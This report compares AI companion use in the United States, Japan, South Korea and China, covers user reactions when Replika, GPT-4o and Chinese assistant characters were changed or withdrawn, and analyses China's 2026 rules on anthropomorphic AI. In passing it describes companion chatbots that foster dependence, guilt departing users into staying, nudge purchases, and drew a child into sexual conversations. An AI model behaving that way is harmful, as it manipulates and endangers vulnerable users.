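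The Americans seem less inclined than the Japanese to prefer AI to people, though part of the difference probably comes from the survey questions. In the Elon survey, 11% would rather talk to AI than to friends or family, compared with 43.6% of the people in Dentsu's survey who often consulted AI. The Elon survey let people answer that they valued both kinds of conversation similarly, and 27% did. Dentsu's question was about "people" rather than friends and family, so it could include people they found difficult, such as a boss.

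Amat-Lefort and colleagues found that using a chatbot for emotional support is far more common in Britain than in France, Germany or the Netherlands.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and is looking for a buyer. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blames legal, regulatory and operational problems and says it will wind the platform down if it receives no suitable offer. Families had sued it, claiming that their teenage children died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the service, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Interest in companion apps has not fallen overall. Worldwide spending inside them rose by about 30% between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, and Zeta's revenue grew fastest, according to figures from the data company Sensor Tower in Digital Today.

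### How two percentages can mislead

In Elon's survey, 31% of American respondents call an AI a friend, while in Yamada's, 16.7% of Japanese respondents have felt love for one. These figures don't show that Americans are almost twice as attached to AI, because love is a much stronger word than friendship. Yamada's total also includes the 7.5% who "rarely" felt love, and falls to 9.2% without them.

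Both percentages cover only certain AI users, not a whole country. The 17% is for people who use AI privately, although Asia Business Daily's headline attributes it to "Japanese". Elon's 31% is for people who use AI socially or for fun. They make up 27% of adult internet users, so about 8% of all adult internet users call an AI a friend.

A fairer comparison would use romance in both countries. In the United States, 9% of companion users had used AI for romantic chat, or about 2.4% of adult internet users. The Japanese figure depends on the share of people who use AI privately, which the article does not give. If that share were 30%, then 2.8% of Japanese people aged 20 to 59 would have felt in love with an AI often or sometimes, and if it were 50%, 4.6% would have. On these estimates, the apparent American lead disappears, and Japan may be slightly ahead.

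Even this comparison of the two surveys can't establish which country's people are more attached to chatbots. People can flirt with a chatbot without loving it, and vice versa. Yamada's sample also included no one over 59, while Elon's included older people, who use AI less.

Most of the other percentages need the same adjustment. The last column of the table shows each result multiplied by the share of people who were eligible to answer the question.

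| Survey | Published result | Who answered | Share of the wider group |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Rise of AI Companions*, United States | 31% call an AI a friend | Adults who use AI socially or for fun | 8% of adult internet users |
| Dentsu 2026, in Onoe, Japan | 43.6% prefer talking to AI | People who often consult AI | 15% of people aged 15–74 |
| Jiji Press, Japan | 12.8% tell AI their worries and complaints | Adults who use generative AI | 4% of adults |
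| Yamada, in Asia Business Daily, Japan | 16.7% have felt in love with AI | People aged 20–59 who use AI privately | Unknown |
| Youth survey, in Xinhua, China | Over 20% only want to chat with AI | All minors, or only those who had used AI | At least 12% or 20% |

### Form, supply and age

The products differ more clearly between countries than the usage percentages do. Japan has character devices and robots, and South Korea's most successful companion app is built around role-play. In China, AI boyfriends entered a market that already included *otome* games, romances for women in which the player dates scripted characters. Americans mostly use general assistants, as do many Japanese people.

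People expect different behaviour from these forms. Soul's users resented a boyfriend who ordered them about, yet one of Zeta's most popular characters is a bully. Zeta's users have chosen to play a part in a story, so an insult belongs to the plot, whereas a Soul user takes condescension personally because the character is supposed to be her own boyfriend. The women in Lai and Cheon's study already knew the domineering hero from romantic fiction, where he is popular. Korean teenagers therefore need not be more tolerant of rudeness than Chinese women, and a comparison of norms should account for the kind of product as well as the country.

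Some of the differences between countries depend on which products companies built and where they offered them. By August 2025 Zeta had drawn more than 300,000 users in Japan, and Scatter Lab said many of them spent longer on it per session than Koreans did. This suggests that the appeal of role-play fiction is not specific to Korea. With-you had the advantage of appearing in an app that young people already used to look for partners. ChatGPT's users don't need to look for a separate companion app, which may be why so many Americans confide in an assistant.

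Supply also responds to demand. Scatter Lab expected people to enjoy a slightly wider choice of characters, but found that they wanted to star in their own stories, so it built the service around that. Supply can also change suddenly for reasons unrelated to what users want. Around the time China's rules took effect, the operators of the assistants Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao announced that they were suspending the assistants' AI agent features. Figures from before July 2026 may no longer describe what Chinese people use.

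Within countries, use varies widely by age. In the United States, about 37% of internet users under 50 counted as companion users, compared with about 16% of those 50 and older. In Japan, teenagers were almost twice as likely as the average respondent to consult AI often. Differences in age structure between countries have a smaller effect on overall use. If American rates applied in a country where 40% of adults were under 50, roughly as in Japan, the overall share of companion users would be about 24%, compared with 27% in the United States.

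Age distorts comparisons more when a survey leaves out an entire age group. The Elon, Jiji and Yamada surveys covered only adults. A survey of adults in South Korea would miss many of Zeta's users and could make the country look much less interested in AI companions than it is.

Women make up most of Zeta's users and, according to research cited by Lai and Cheon, most of the people in China who adopt AI partners. In the United States, men were more likely than women to be companion users (30% versus 24%). Neither supply nor age obviously explains these differences. The US result could reflect different norms about who may seek comfort from a machine, or Elon's decision to count amusement as companionship.

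## What users did when companions were changed or withdrawn

When a company changes or withdraws an AI companion, it creates a rough natural experiment, because one thing changes for many people at once without researchers arranging it. Users' grief shows how attached they were, but their norms are easier to see in whom they blame, what they think the company owed them and how they judge other users' reactions.

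Researchers have studied three such events: Replika's removal of erotic role-play in 2023, OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o in 2025, and the closure of companion characters on three Chinese assistants in 2026. The products, the amount of notice and the political setting all differed, so differences in how users reacted are not necessarily cultural.

### Replika, February 2023

In February 2023 Luka, Replika's parent company, stopped the app's companions from engaging in erotic role-play after an order from Italy's data protection authority. The company applied the change worldwide and gave users no warning. Companions that used to flirt back now replied "let's change the subject". In late March Luka let users who had joined before 1 February return to the earlier version.

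De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, compared 12,793 posts on Replika's Reddit forums from before and after the change. Negative posts rose from about 23 to 141 a day, and from 25% to 38% of all posts. The share did not rise in the same weeks of 2022 or after another Replika update in June 2023, so this change was probably responsible.

The researchers read 100 of the posts that their software had labelled as sad. Of these, 65 did express sadness, and 40 linked it to losing the companion altogether. The number of posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, which was still less than 1% of the total, and the number mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321.

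Users also responded with grief rather than annoyance when an update in December 2020 erased their shared history with their companions, according to *Companion AI and Ethical Design* (2026). De Freitas and colleagues think this grief and the grief over losing sex have the same cause, "identity discontinuity", the sense that the companion is no longer the same one. They tested this by asking 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. When the companion turned cold, users' expected mourning averaged 51 on a 100-point scale, compared with 8 when nothing changed. If the company offered to restore the old companion, the average fell to 39.

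Users can experience even an improvement as a loss. In another experiment, De Freitas and colleagues told some users that their companion could now talk to thousands of people at once and was deeply in love with over 600 of them. Expected mourning averaged 40, compared with 14 when nothing changed. Soul's users in China were angry to find that their AI boyfriend had other "wives", so expecting a companion to be faithful doesn't seem specific to one culture.

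### GPT-4o, August 2025 and February 2026

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, then restored it within days after protests. Many of the protesters used the hashtag #keep4o.

*The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) is the most direct comparison between languages. Naito searched for terms such as "4o" and analysed 74 Japanese and 76 English posts from 8 and 9 August, more than 90% of them from X. Naito and an OpenAI model each sorted the posts into six categories. A post counted as attachment if it described GPT-4o as something like a friend or partner, or reacted emotionally to losing its personality. Technical complaints and passing jokes did not count.

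By this measure, 58 of the Japanese posts (78%) and 29 of the English posts (38%) expressed attachment. The odds of expressing attachment were 5.9 times as high in Japanese posts (58 to 16) as in English posts (29 to 47), with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 12.1. English posts more often contained insults (7 versus 1) or criticism of matters such as platform governance (6 versus 1). Naito explains the difference with the theory that Japanese people see themselves as more interdependent and so express the loss of a relationship, while English speakers turn to protest, irony and humour.

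The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the coding may exaggerate it. Naito and the model disagreed about 27 posts, and Naito alone made the final decision. Emotionally ambiguous posts were more common in Japanese, and Naito's rule was to put them in the more emotional category. If all 27 disputed posts were Japanese and Naito wrongly counted them as attachment, the Japanese share would fall to 42%, close to the English share. The true error must be smaller, because some of the disputed posts were in English.

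Naito and the model agreed on 82% of posts. Naito also reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, but kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, so the real kappa should be lower.

English speakers' jokes explain only part of the gap in attachment. Nearly a third of the English posts fitted none of the main categories, often because they were memes. Among the posts that could be classified, 91% of the Japanese ones and 56% of the English ones showed attachment. However, the study measures how people expressed themselves in public, and someone who posts a sarcastic meme may be just as upset as someone who writes about crying all morning. Naito notes that Japanese online culture often favours personal stories.

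Language is also a poor guide to a user's country, since people post in English from all over the world. Naito does not report how many people wrote the 150 posts, and a few prolific users could strongly influence a sample of this size. Japanese participants in the experiments described earlier were not especially impressed by a chatbot after talking to it, so it would be risky to conclude from these posts that Japanese people in general are more attached to AI.

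A second study of English posts from the same period found less attachment. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 #keep4o posts from 381 accounts. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o, 11 percentage points fewer than in Naito's English sample, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical purposes. How posts are collected and coded can evidently change the result substantially, though by much less than the 40-point gap Naito found between languages.

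OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, this time with about two weeks' notice. Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages for *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* and found that posting under the hashtag still peaked around that date. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% cited trust, emotional support or the relationship, and 29% cited users' rights. These percentages are approximate because a language model coded the posts, and Wu has so far checked only its coding of reasons against a human's, on 200 posts.

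### China, summer 2026

Three large Chinese companies shut down the features that let users create their own AI characters, or "agents", in their assistants. Some users had made romantic partners, and others had recreated relatives who had died.

Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Companions Disappear*, compiled the terms from reproductions of the companies' notices and from news reports:

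| Assistant | Closure | What users could save |
|---|---|---|
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | 30 June | Conversations no longer displayed after closure; users had to copy them beforehand |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 15 July | Conversations and character information available to view and save until 15 October |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 10 July in a notice about user-created characters, 15 July in a broader notice | Export before closure only |

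ByteDance directed Doubao's users to Maoxiang, its app for AI characters. Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) describes the three months as time for users to move their data there, but according to Yuan and colleagues, the notice suggested Maoxiang only for creating new characters. Several other apps reported an influx of users from Doubao and Qwen.

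Li Linlin, a 24-year-old who had exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend over two years, cried for days. "It was like we were forced to be separated by our parents," she told Fu (2026) in *‘I still miss him’*. Other users deleted the apps in protest, and some campaigned for people to phone the companies and the authorities.

Yuan and colleagues studied 89 posts on Xiaohongshu, also called RedNote, with more than 3,400 comments and replies. Users' reactions varied more than the news reports suggest. Some refused to delete the original character in case the company brought it back. One user said goodbye and resolved to be self-reliant, but commenters urged them to keep campaigning. Others started talking to new characters but still checked whether the old one, rebuilt elsewhere, remembered them.

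### Who users blamed

Replika users directed much of their anger at the company, although a regulator's order had prompted the change. "Refund", "company" and "subscription" were among the most frequent words in emotionally negative posts. No regulator had ordered the change to GPT-4o, and some users addressed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, by his first name, with one writing, "This feels cruel, Sam."

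Chinese users disagreed about whether to blame the new rules or the companies. Some thought the rules had left companies little choice, and one compared the companies to students blamed for failing an exam they had too little time to finish. Others suspected that the companies had acted for commercial reasons, either because consumer features earned less than business customers or because ByteDance wanted to move people to Maoxiang. According to Fu, many Chinese people also suspected that the rules were partly meant to encourage people to have more children.

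Users who blamed ByteDance pointed out that Maoxiang stayed open under the same rules. Their argument is reasonable, since the rules ban virtual partners only for minors. One commenter answered that Maoxiang had its own safeguards and was meant more for role-play, and others disputed whether that mattered. Replika's and GPT-4o's users couldn't make this comparison because only one company was involved in each case. The divided blame in China may therefore have more to do with the number of companies than with Chinese attitudes to authority.

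Censorship makes it harder to compare whom users blamed. Yuan and colleagues originally selected 120 Xiaohongshu posts, but 31 disappeared before the team could collect the discussions. Posts written after the closures disappeared most often (14 of 34, compared with 10 of 56 from before). Users may have deleted them, or the platform may have removed them. Some users also urged restraint because outside attention might threaten everyone's access. The surviving posts include criticism of the rules, but they aren't enough to establish how common it was.

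### Whether a rebuilt companion is the same one

Many Chinese users tried to move their companions. Some copied character descriptions, conversations, pictures and voice recordings into other apps, while others connected their own software to a company's language model or ran a model on their own computers. Volunteers shared export tools and helped strangers sort their chat records. This help was not always enough. One person who was advised to rebuild a companion at home replied that they had no computer.

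Even with a complete record, a companion could seem unfamiliar after the move. One user found that conversation still came naturally and that the companion knew details from their past. Another said the companion's changed manner felt like losing a lover for a second time. Users judged a companion by whether it could bring up shared memories at the right moment and still sound like itself, both of which depend partly on the underlying model.

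GPT-4o's users wrote much less about moving to another service. Only 2.3% of the posts that Wu could analyse were mainly about alternatives. Lai argues that people thought of their companion as inseparable from the model, as in the post "Without the 4o, he's not Rui". If Rui exists only in GPT-4o, taking him to another company makes no sense, and the remaining option is to demand the model back.

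Culture may explain little of that difference. Chinese users had built their characters themselves and often had a written description they could take with them. GPT-4o users also had good reason to protest, because OpenAI had reversed its decision within days the first time. The closures in China resulted from national rules, so a reversal was less likely.

Some Chinese users called people who moved to Maoxiang traitors, while others saw moving as a way to protect the relationship. Those who called them traitors were applying an ordinary rule about human relationships, that one shouldn't abandon a partner, even though the company had already removed the partner.

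### Claims to continuity

Users in each case thought that a company should not simply end a relationship it had encouraged. Of the GPT-4o posts that made an explicit demand, users asked OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility in 46%, to continue their access to the model in 42%, to give them more control over which model they used in 20%, and to provide compensation or similar remedies in only 1%.

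The way OpenAI made the change also seems to have mattered. Lai found appeals to rights or choice in 16 of the 31 posts (52%) that used strongly coercive words, such as "forced", compared with 15% of posts with little or no complaint about losing choice. Coercive words had no similar association with expressions of grief. With only 31 posts in the coercive group, the result is suggestive at best.

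Chinese users also made rights claims, arguing that the closures violated consumer rights, disposed of their digital property and cut services without their agreement. They appealed to consumer agencies, regulators and courts. Naito's contrast between Japanese grief and English-language protest therefore doesn't fully hold across East Asia.

Many Chinese users said they would have accepted identity checks or reasonable fees if their existing relationships could continue, and some supported stronger protections for minors. They also asked for longer notice, complete exports and permission to read old conversations. Companies had rarely planned for these modest requests. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) write in *"Death" of a Chatbot* that no platform had deliberately designed a way for these relationships to end. Li never got to say goodbye to her boyfriend, and an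 English-speaking user wished for a chance to say goodbye to a GPT-4o companion called Hugh.

When angry Doubao users proposed flooding Maoxiang with bad reviews, others objected that Maoxiang users loved their companions too. This objection is better evidence of a norm than grief is, because it concerns how users should treat each other.

### People who did not post

All three sets of posts overrepresent people who were upset. Lai and Wu searched for a hashtag that calls for keeping GPT-4o, so they would have missed most people who were indifferent to its removal. Wu's posts came from only 6,270 accounts, averaging about ten posts each. Yuan and colleagues used search terms such as "AI lover" and "opposition to AI-agent removal". The Replika study has the advantage of covering the same forums before the change, but daily posts quadrupled afterwards, and some of the increase may have been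 from people who came only to complain.

The headline on Fu's report refers to "millions" of bereft Chinese users, but the article gives no figure for how many grieved. Parents who were relieved to see the characters go would have had little reason to join these discussions, and the researchers did not seek them out.

There is only scattered evidence of what outsiders thought. During the launch of GPT-5, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy, and a member of OpenAI's technical staff later posted "I hope it dies soon" about the model. In about 13% of the #keep4o posts that made a demand, users objected to the stigma against GPT-4o's users or their relationships with AI. In China, Song Wenxin, a 22-year-old designer, told Fu that she was not very attached to AI but sympathised with people who were. She had relied on it when she moved to Chengdu for her first job and had no friends her own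 age there.

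## China's rules, from generative AI to companions

China's first rules for generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023 and, according to an official Q&A, covered services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in China. Only one clause dealt with emotional attachment. It required providers to take effective measures to stop minors from relying too much on AI or becoming addicted to it. According to Singer and Sheehan, the call to combat addiction came with no details, and no enforcement followed. Providers also had to uphold "core socialist values", the Communist Party's official list of values such as patriotism and harmony. These content rules were vague too, but several months later TC260, a committee that writes technical standards for the internet regulator, set out how to test training data and model outputs for illegal material.

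The limits on games, which regulators later drew on for AI, were much stricter. Since 2021, people under 18 have been allowed to play online games only between 8 and 9 p.m. on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. Rules from 2022 on recommendation algorithms also required a mode for minors that restricts content and hours (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026, *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*).

Some companion apps ran into trouble before China had rules for them. Glow, an early app from MiniMax, the maker of Xingye, disappeared from Chinese app stores in 2023. In June 2025 regulators summoned the company behind Zhumengdao, an app for chatting with AI characters. According to Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin's *Precise Regulation in the Field of AI Anthropomorphic Interactive Services and Its Achievement* (2026), state media reported that such apps had drawn a 10-year-old girl into sexual conversations and led her to harm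 herself.

In that case the messages themselves were harmful. The legal scholar Chen Zihan (2026) argues in *从拟人化互动服务管理看人工智能治理中的规范延展* that a series of individually acceptable messages from a companion can also add up to emotional manipulation. A censor who checks one message at a time would miss this. Chen therefore sees the 2026 Measures as a move from regulating content to regulating relationships, which requires officials to examine how a product works and what its makers want from it.

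### Which services count

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued the Measures with four other government bodies on 10 April 2026. Article 2 limits them to services that simulate a person and offer sustained emotional interaction. Zhang Linghan, who heads an AI law institute in Beijing, told Southern Metropolis Daily (*拟人化互动服务之变*, 2026) that "sustained" is the key word. Zhang thinks a work tool that secretly adds emotional memory and gradually becomes a companion would break the rules. A general assistant could therefore come under the Measures even if nobody markets it as a companion. Zhang also thinks Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao closed their user-made characters because they could not check each one for this.

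Lawyers disagree about whether the Measures cover foreign companies. The Measures apply to services for the public in China, and Latham & Watkins think they are unlikely to apply to providers abroad. But Jia Weiheng and Long Jiwei (2026), in a *速评* ("quick comment") on the draft, thought its almost identical wording could cover a service offered from outside the country.

The Measures also promote some kinds of companionship. Article 6 encourages providers to expand into childcare, company for older people and support for particular groups. Dong and Wang point out that a 2025 State Council plan calls for faster development of companion-type AI applications. The Measures are therefore poor evidence that Chinese officials disapprove of emotional bonds with AI in general.

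### Flattery, dependence and the goals of a service

The provision of Article 8 most specific to companions bans catering to users excessively and inducing emotional dependence or addiction in ways that damage their real relationships. Another bans using emotional manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. When a woman confided in Soul's virtual boyfriend, it suggested that she buy a virtual ice cream. This may have come close to breaking the second rule, though a regulator would have to decide whether such a small purchase harmed her.

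The article also bans verbal abuse that damages a user's dignity or mental health. A character like the school bully on South Korea's Zeta might break this rule, even if the user chose a story about being bullied.

In City-Yuwa's translation, the ban on inducing dependence applies only if the user's real relationships also suffer. If a man with no close friends or family came to depend on an AI partner, the provider could argue that he had no relationships to damage. The Measures also do not define "excessively", so it is unclear when sympathy becomes flattery.

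Article 10 prohibits providers from making it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users psychologically or induce addiction and dependence. Providers must also be able to warn of excessive dependence and guide users on emotional boundaries. A company that optimised for long conversations, as Microsoft did with XiaoIce, would not necessarily break this article, because it could describe its goal as user satisfaction. To show a breach, a regulator would need to examine the metrics the company used to choose its features.

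Yao Rong, a professor of education, argues in 钟's (2026) article *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界* that pop-ups and a mode for minors do not prove that a platform has done its duty. Yao says it also matters whether the design encourages endless interaction and whether the platform acts when it finds a risk.

Under Article 11, training data must come from lawful sources and conform to core socialist values. Providers must also use techniques such as adversarial training, in which developers try to provoke bad replies and then train the model to avoid them. The state thus sets part of the alignment target. But developers still decide how quickly a companion should become affectionate and how it should comfort someone, because the article doesn't cover either. Users of Soul's AI boyfriend complained about both.

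### What happens in a crisis

Article 12 requires users to register and provide information such as their age and a guardian or emergency contact. Under Article 13, if a provider finds that a user is in extreme distress, the service must promptly produce calming messages and encourage the user to seek help. If the user faces a major financial loss or clearly shows an intention to commit suicide or self-harm, the provider must offer assistance and promptly notify the guardian or emergency contact.

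The second response could save a life, but if a user hides their AI partner from their family, a call to their sister might reveal the relationship as well as the danger. Users who fear this may tell the chatbot less. Article 13 requires providers to protect privacy while they look for signs of risk, but it does not specify how to do both. In the interview with Legal Affairs Reference, Xin Yanyan says regulators will have to keep working out in practice how to balance users' autonomy with their protection.

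### Two reminders and a way out

Article 18 requires providers to make clear to users that they are dealing with an AI service and not a person. When a provider finds signs of dependence, it must also notify the user that the content comes from AI. After every two hours of continuous use, it must remind the user to watch the time, whether or not it has found such signs.

Reports often merge the notice about AI with the reminder to take a break. Scientific American's *China's Plans for Humanlike AI Could Set the Tone* said the draft required a notice about AI at login and again every two hours, but the draft's two-hour message suggested taking a break. Latham & Watkins' summary of the final text lists both reminders as responses to signs of dependence.

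The difference affects who gets a reminder. Someone who chats for two and a half hours in one sitting, just once, gets the time reminder without showing any sign of dependence. Someone who has ten 20-minute conversations every day spends over three hours on the app but never triggers that reminder. The provider would have to notice the pattern and judge whether it amounts to dependence.

Notifying users that they are talking to an AI may not achieve much. The lawyers 段, 王 and colleagues (2026), in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, expect emotional dependence to become much less likely when users clearly know that they are talking to a machine. But Yao thinks children may gradually care less about whether a companion is a machine than about whether it responds to them. The case of the Japanese woman who held a wedding with her ChatGPT partner fits Yao's view, since she knew that her partner was an AI.

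Article 19 requires providers to offer an easy way to leave. When a user asks to stop by clicking a button, speaking or typing a keyword, the provider must end the service promptly and may not prolong the conversation to keep the user from leaving. Xin cites research from abroad in which chatbots made departing users feel guilty, a tactic Article 19 seems to prohibit. It is less clear whether the rule covers XiaoIce's change of subject when the salesman said he was going to bed, since he had not asked it to stop.

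### Minors, older people and the dead

Article 14 bans virtual intimate relationships for everyone under 18, even with parental consent. For other anthropomorphic services, providers need a parent's or guardian's consent only if the child is under 14. A 16-year-old may therefore talk to an AI tutor that comforts her without asking her parents, but she may not have an AI boyfriend. It is less clear whether the ban covers an AI best friend, because the article gives virtual relatives and virtual partners as examples of intimate relationships but leaves the list open-ended.

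Providers must also identify minors and switch them to a minor mode with reminders of reality and optional time limits. Parents must be able to receive safety alerts, see a summary of their child's use, block particular characters and limit spending. Unlike the rules for games, the Measures set no maximum number of hours. 钟 found that some platforms voluntarily go further and lock minors out from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m.

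Much of what children do with AI remains lawful. 钟 reports that nearly half of the Chinese minors in the 2025 survey turned to AI when something was troubling them. A child can do that with an ordinary assistant, without treating it as a parent or a partner.

Article 15 requires providers to give older users guidance on healthy use, display safety warnings prominently and respond promptly to requests for help, but it does not bar these users from talking to AI versions of their dead spouses.

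If that companion also had her husband's face and voice, a second set of rules might apply. In April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration published draft rules on digital virtual humans and invited comments until 6 May. 段 and colleagues explain that the Measures govern how an algorithm interacts with people, while the draft governs whose identity it takes on. A company would need a person's separate consent to build a virtual human from their sensitive personal information, and would have to cancel the virtual human if the person withdrew it. The draft also covers the use of dead people's likenesses and requires a visible "digital human" label throughout.

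### What changed between the draft and the final text

The Cyberspace Administration's draft of the Measures, published on 27 December 2025, differed from the final text in several ways that matter for companions.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | Final Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Emotional interaction in general | Sustained emotional interaction; customer service, work assistants and similar services excluded if they do not involve it |
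| User raises suicide or self-harm | A human takes over the conversation, and the provider contacts a guardian or emergency contact | The provider offers help and contacts a guardian or emergency contact; no duty for a human to take over |
| Minors | Guardian's consent for emotional companionship | No virtual partners or relatives under 18; consent for other services under 14 |
| Older users | No imitation of their relatives or other specific people in their lives | Ban removed |
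| Values in training data | Core socialist values and "excellent traditional Chinese culture" | Core socialist values; no mention of traditional culture |
| Training on conversations | Separate consent for all user interaction data | Separate consent only for sensitive personal information |
| Two hours of continuous use | Suggestion to pause | Reminder to watch the time |
| Fines | None | 10,000 to 200,000 yuan |

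The final text is easier on companies in most of these respects, but it is stricter about intimate relationships for minors and adds fines. Singer and Sheehan had predicted that regulators would soften the rule on consent. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* explains that nearly all Chinese consumer AI products train on users' conversations by default and let people opt out. The draft would have required companies to ask each user first, which Geopolitechs expected to make the data almost impossible to obtain.

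The softer rule may help makers of general assistants more than makers of companions. Chinese law treats health information as sensitive, so a conversation about depression would probably still require separate consent. People share a lot of this kind of information with companions.

The requirement for a human to take over also had critics. Singer and Sheehan cite the legal scholar Jeremy Daum, who warned that a stranger suddenly appearing in a conversation the user thought was private could make a crisis worse. The final text avoids that risk but still brings in someone the user knows.

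The change to the training data rule is the most relevant to cultural differences. The draft would have required companies to train companions on material that reflects traditional Chinese culture, and Geopolitechs doubted that companies could turn this into concrete steps. The Measures dropped this requirement, so they impose political values on companions but do not require them to express affection or sympathy in a traditionally Chinese way.

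The final Measures also dropped a provision in the draft that let parents have their child's chat history deleted. Geopolitechs imagined a 16-year-old whose parents decide that she is addicted and erase years of conversations with the only companion she confides in. The final Measures let users copy their chat records, whereas the draft mentioned only deletion. This right took effect too late for people whose Yuanbao characters closed on 30 June.

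### How to detect emotional interaction

Regulators need a way to tell when a conversation counts as emotional interaction. Singer and Sheehan describe a proposal by Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar and member of TC260, who suggested three criteria:

1. The AI can recognise emotions, and this function is active.
2. The results affect what the AI produces.
3. The AI shows a "structured empathetic style".

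Under Hong's test, a conversation that meets any two of the three criteria would count as emotional interaction. XiaoIce, as its engineers described it in 2018, would meet all three, because it labelled the user's mood, chose its reply accordingly and had a sympathetic persona. A chatbot that begins every answer with a scripted "I'm sorry to hear that" would meet only the third. A customer-service system that detects an angry caller and softens its tone would meet the first two, so the conversation would count even if the caller only wanted a refund.

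Large language models are harder to classify because they usually have no separate component for recognising emotions. They respond to a sad message through the same process that produces all their other replies, so it is unclear how an inspector would establish that emotion recognition is "active".

Hong was also writing about the draft, which did not require the interaction to be sustained. None of the three criteria measures how long a relationship lasts, so regulators would need a further test for the final Measures. Dong and Wang propose looking at the relationship instead of the technology. They would ask whether the exchanges continue over time, whether the AI adapts to one user's history, whether it goes beyond a task to offer comfort or company, and whether its main purpose is something other than completing tasks. A service would not have to meet all four conditions. This approach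 suits language models better, but it requires more judgement than checking whether software is running.

TC260 had invited proposals for a technical standard on anthropomorphic AI by February 2026. China's rules on labelling AI-generated content took effect with their standard in September 2025, but the companion rules took effect without one. On 15 July Fan Kefeng, deputy head of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, said that supporting standards still had to be developed, according to Economic Information Daily in *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (2026). No published standard seems to have followed. Zhang considers the missing thresholds the biggest difficulty in applying the Measures, because companies have no numbers for judging when they are inducing addiction or when a user's distress requires a person to step in.

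### Criticism from Chinese scholars

Dong and Wang support the Measures but think they are too imprecise. They object that the definition of emotional interaction is vague and that the rules do not distinguish a company that runs a companion app from one that supplies the underlying model. The supplier may not know that anyone is using its model for romance. Dong and Wang would hold the supplier responsible for harm in the app only if it knew, or should have known, about a risky use and failed to take reasonable precautions.

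Dong and Wang Bin also criticise the Measures for identifying vulnerable users by age alone. A 35-year-old with severe depression gets no special protection before a crisis, while a healthy 70-year-old does. Wang Zhechen, a psychology researcher at Fudan University, told Xinhua that children and older people are more prone to becoming attached to AI, even if they don't use it most. That is some reason to use age, but it is a claim about averages, and Dong and Wang Bin are right that many vulnerable people are neither young nor old.

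Dong and Wang's solution also has problems. They want providers to assess users' mental state before activating features such as a customised romantic partner, using questionnaires, behaviour and any medical records the user offers. A company would then hold very private information about people who might have come to it because they couldn't face seeing a therapist. Dong and Wang would ban providers from using the results for advertising or pricing and let users appeal to a human reviewer. They also propose that people with mental health problems should need a designated contact's agreement to use a companion, but insist that this contact should not control access, which seems contradictory.

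Chen addresses the opposite worry, that the state will interfere too much. Chen argues that using a companion voluntarily is not the same as acting autonomously, because the product may weaken the user's ability to choose. This argument could justify almost any restriction, but Chen considers firm bans justified for minors and thinks adults should mainly get reminders, rights and a reliable way to leave. In *价值嵌入与程序防御* (2026), an analysis of the draft, Xin describes China's approach as recognising users' vulnerability and treating artificial intimacy as a matter for society as well as the individual.

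Most replies to the industry's concerns have come from experts quoted in state media. Huang Wenhong, a researcher at a government-affiliated institute, told 科技日报 (*AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线*, 2026) that the rules set safety limits for user-made AI agents without holding them back. Huang accepted that compliance costs would rise at first but expected low-quality and sexually suggestive products to be hurt most. This does not answer Zhang's objection about thresholds, since careful companies also need to know where the limits are.

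### Penalties and enforcement

Under Article 22, providers must carry out a safety assessment and submit it to the provincial regulator when they launch an anthropomorphic service, add related features, or reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, among other cases. Article 23 requires the assessment to cover users' ages, how long they use the service, and how the service handles crises and protects minors and older people. The data on hours of use can identify heavy users, but Article 23 doesn't specifically require providers to assess whether those users have stopped seeing their friends.

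Where other laws provide no penalty, Article 30 lets regulators issue warnings, order corrections and suspend new registrations. If a provider refuses to make changes or the case is serious, regulators can order it to stop the service and fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000). The fine rises to between 100,000 and 200,000 yuan if the violation harms someone's life or health. These sums are trivial for a large company, so the power to close a service is a much stronger deterrent.

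Enforcement against companion apps began before the Measures took effect. In April and May 2026, reporters from Southern Metropolis Daily tested several apps and found sexually suggestive characters and a youth mode that users could skip with one tap. Local regulators then had one of the apps, EchoMe, removed from app stores, and it had not returned by 21 July. Zhumengdao began requiring adults to verify their identity. Another app, MoMood, suspended its service in May. When the reporters tried it in July, it offered minors only English practice and emotional counselling.

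These checks also affect adults. 钟 found that users of MoMood and another app, EVE, had to provide their name, national identity number and an emergency contact's phone number to prove they were over 18. This may deter people who want to keep an AI partner secret more than a pop-up every two hours would.

China's national enforcement figures mostly concern AI products other than companions. In the first phase of a campaign that began in April, regulators acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps, AI agents and other products, according to 中国网信网's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). That phase focused on problems such as unregistered models, weak safety filters and missing labels. A commentator in Southern Metropolis Daily attributed 14,000 removed agents to Shanghai alone, but the regulator's figure is for the whole country.

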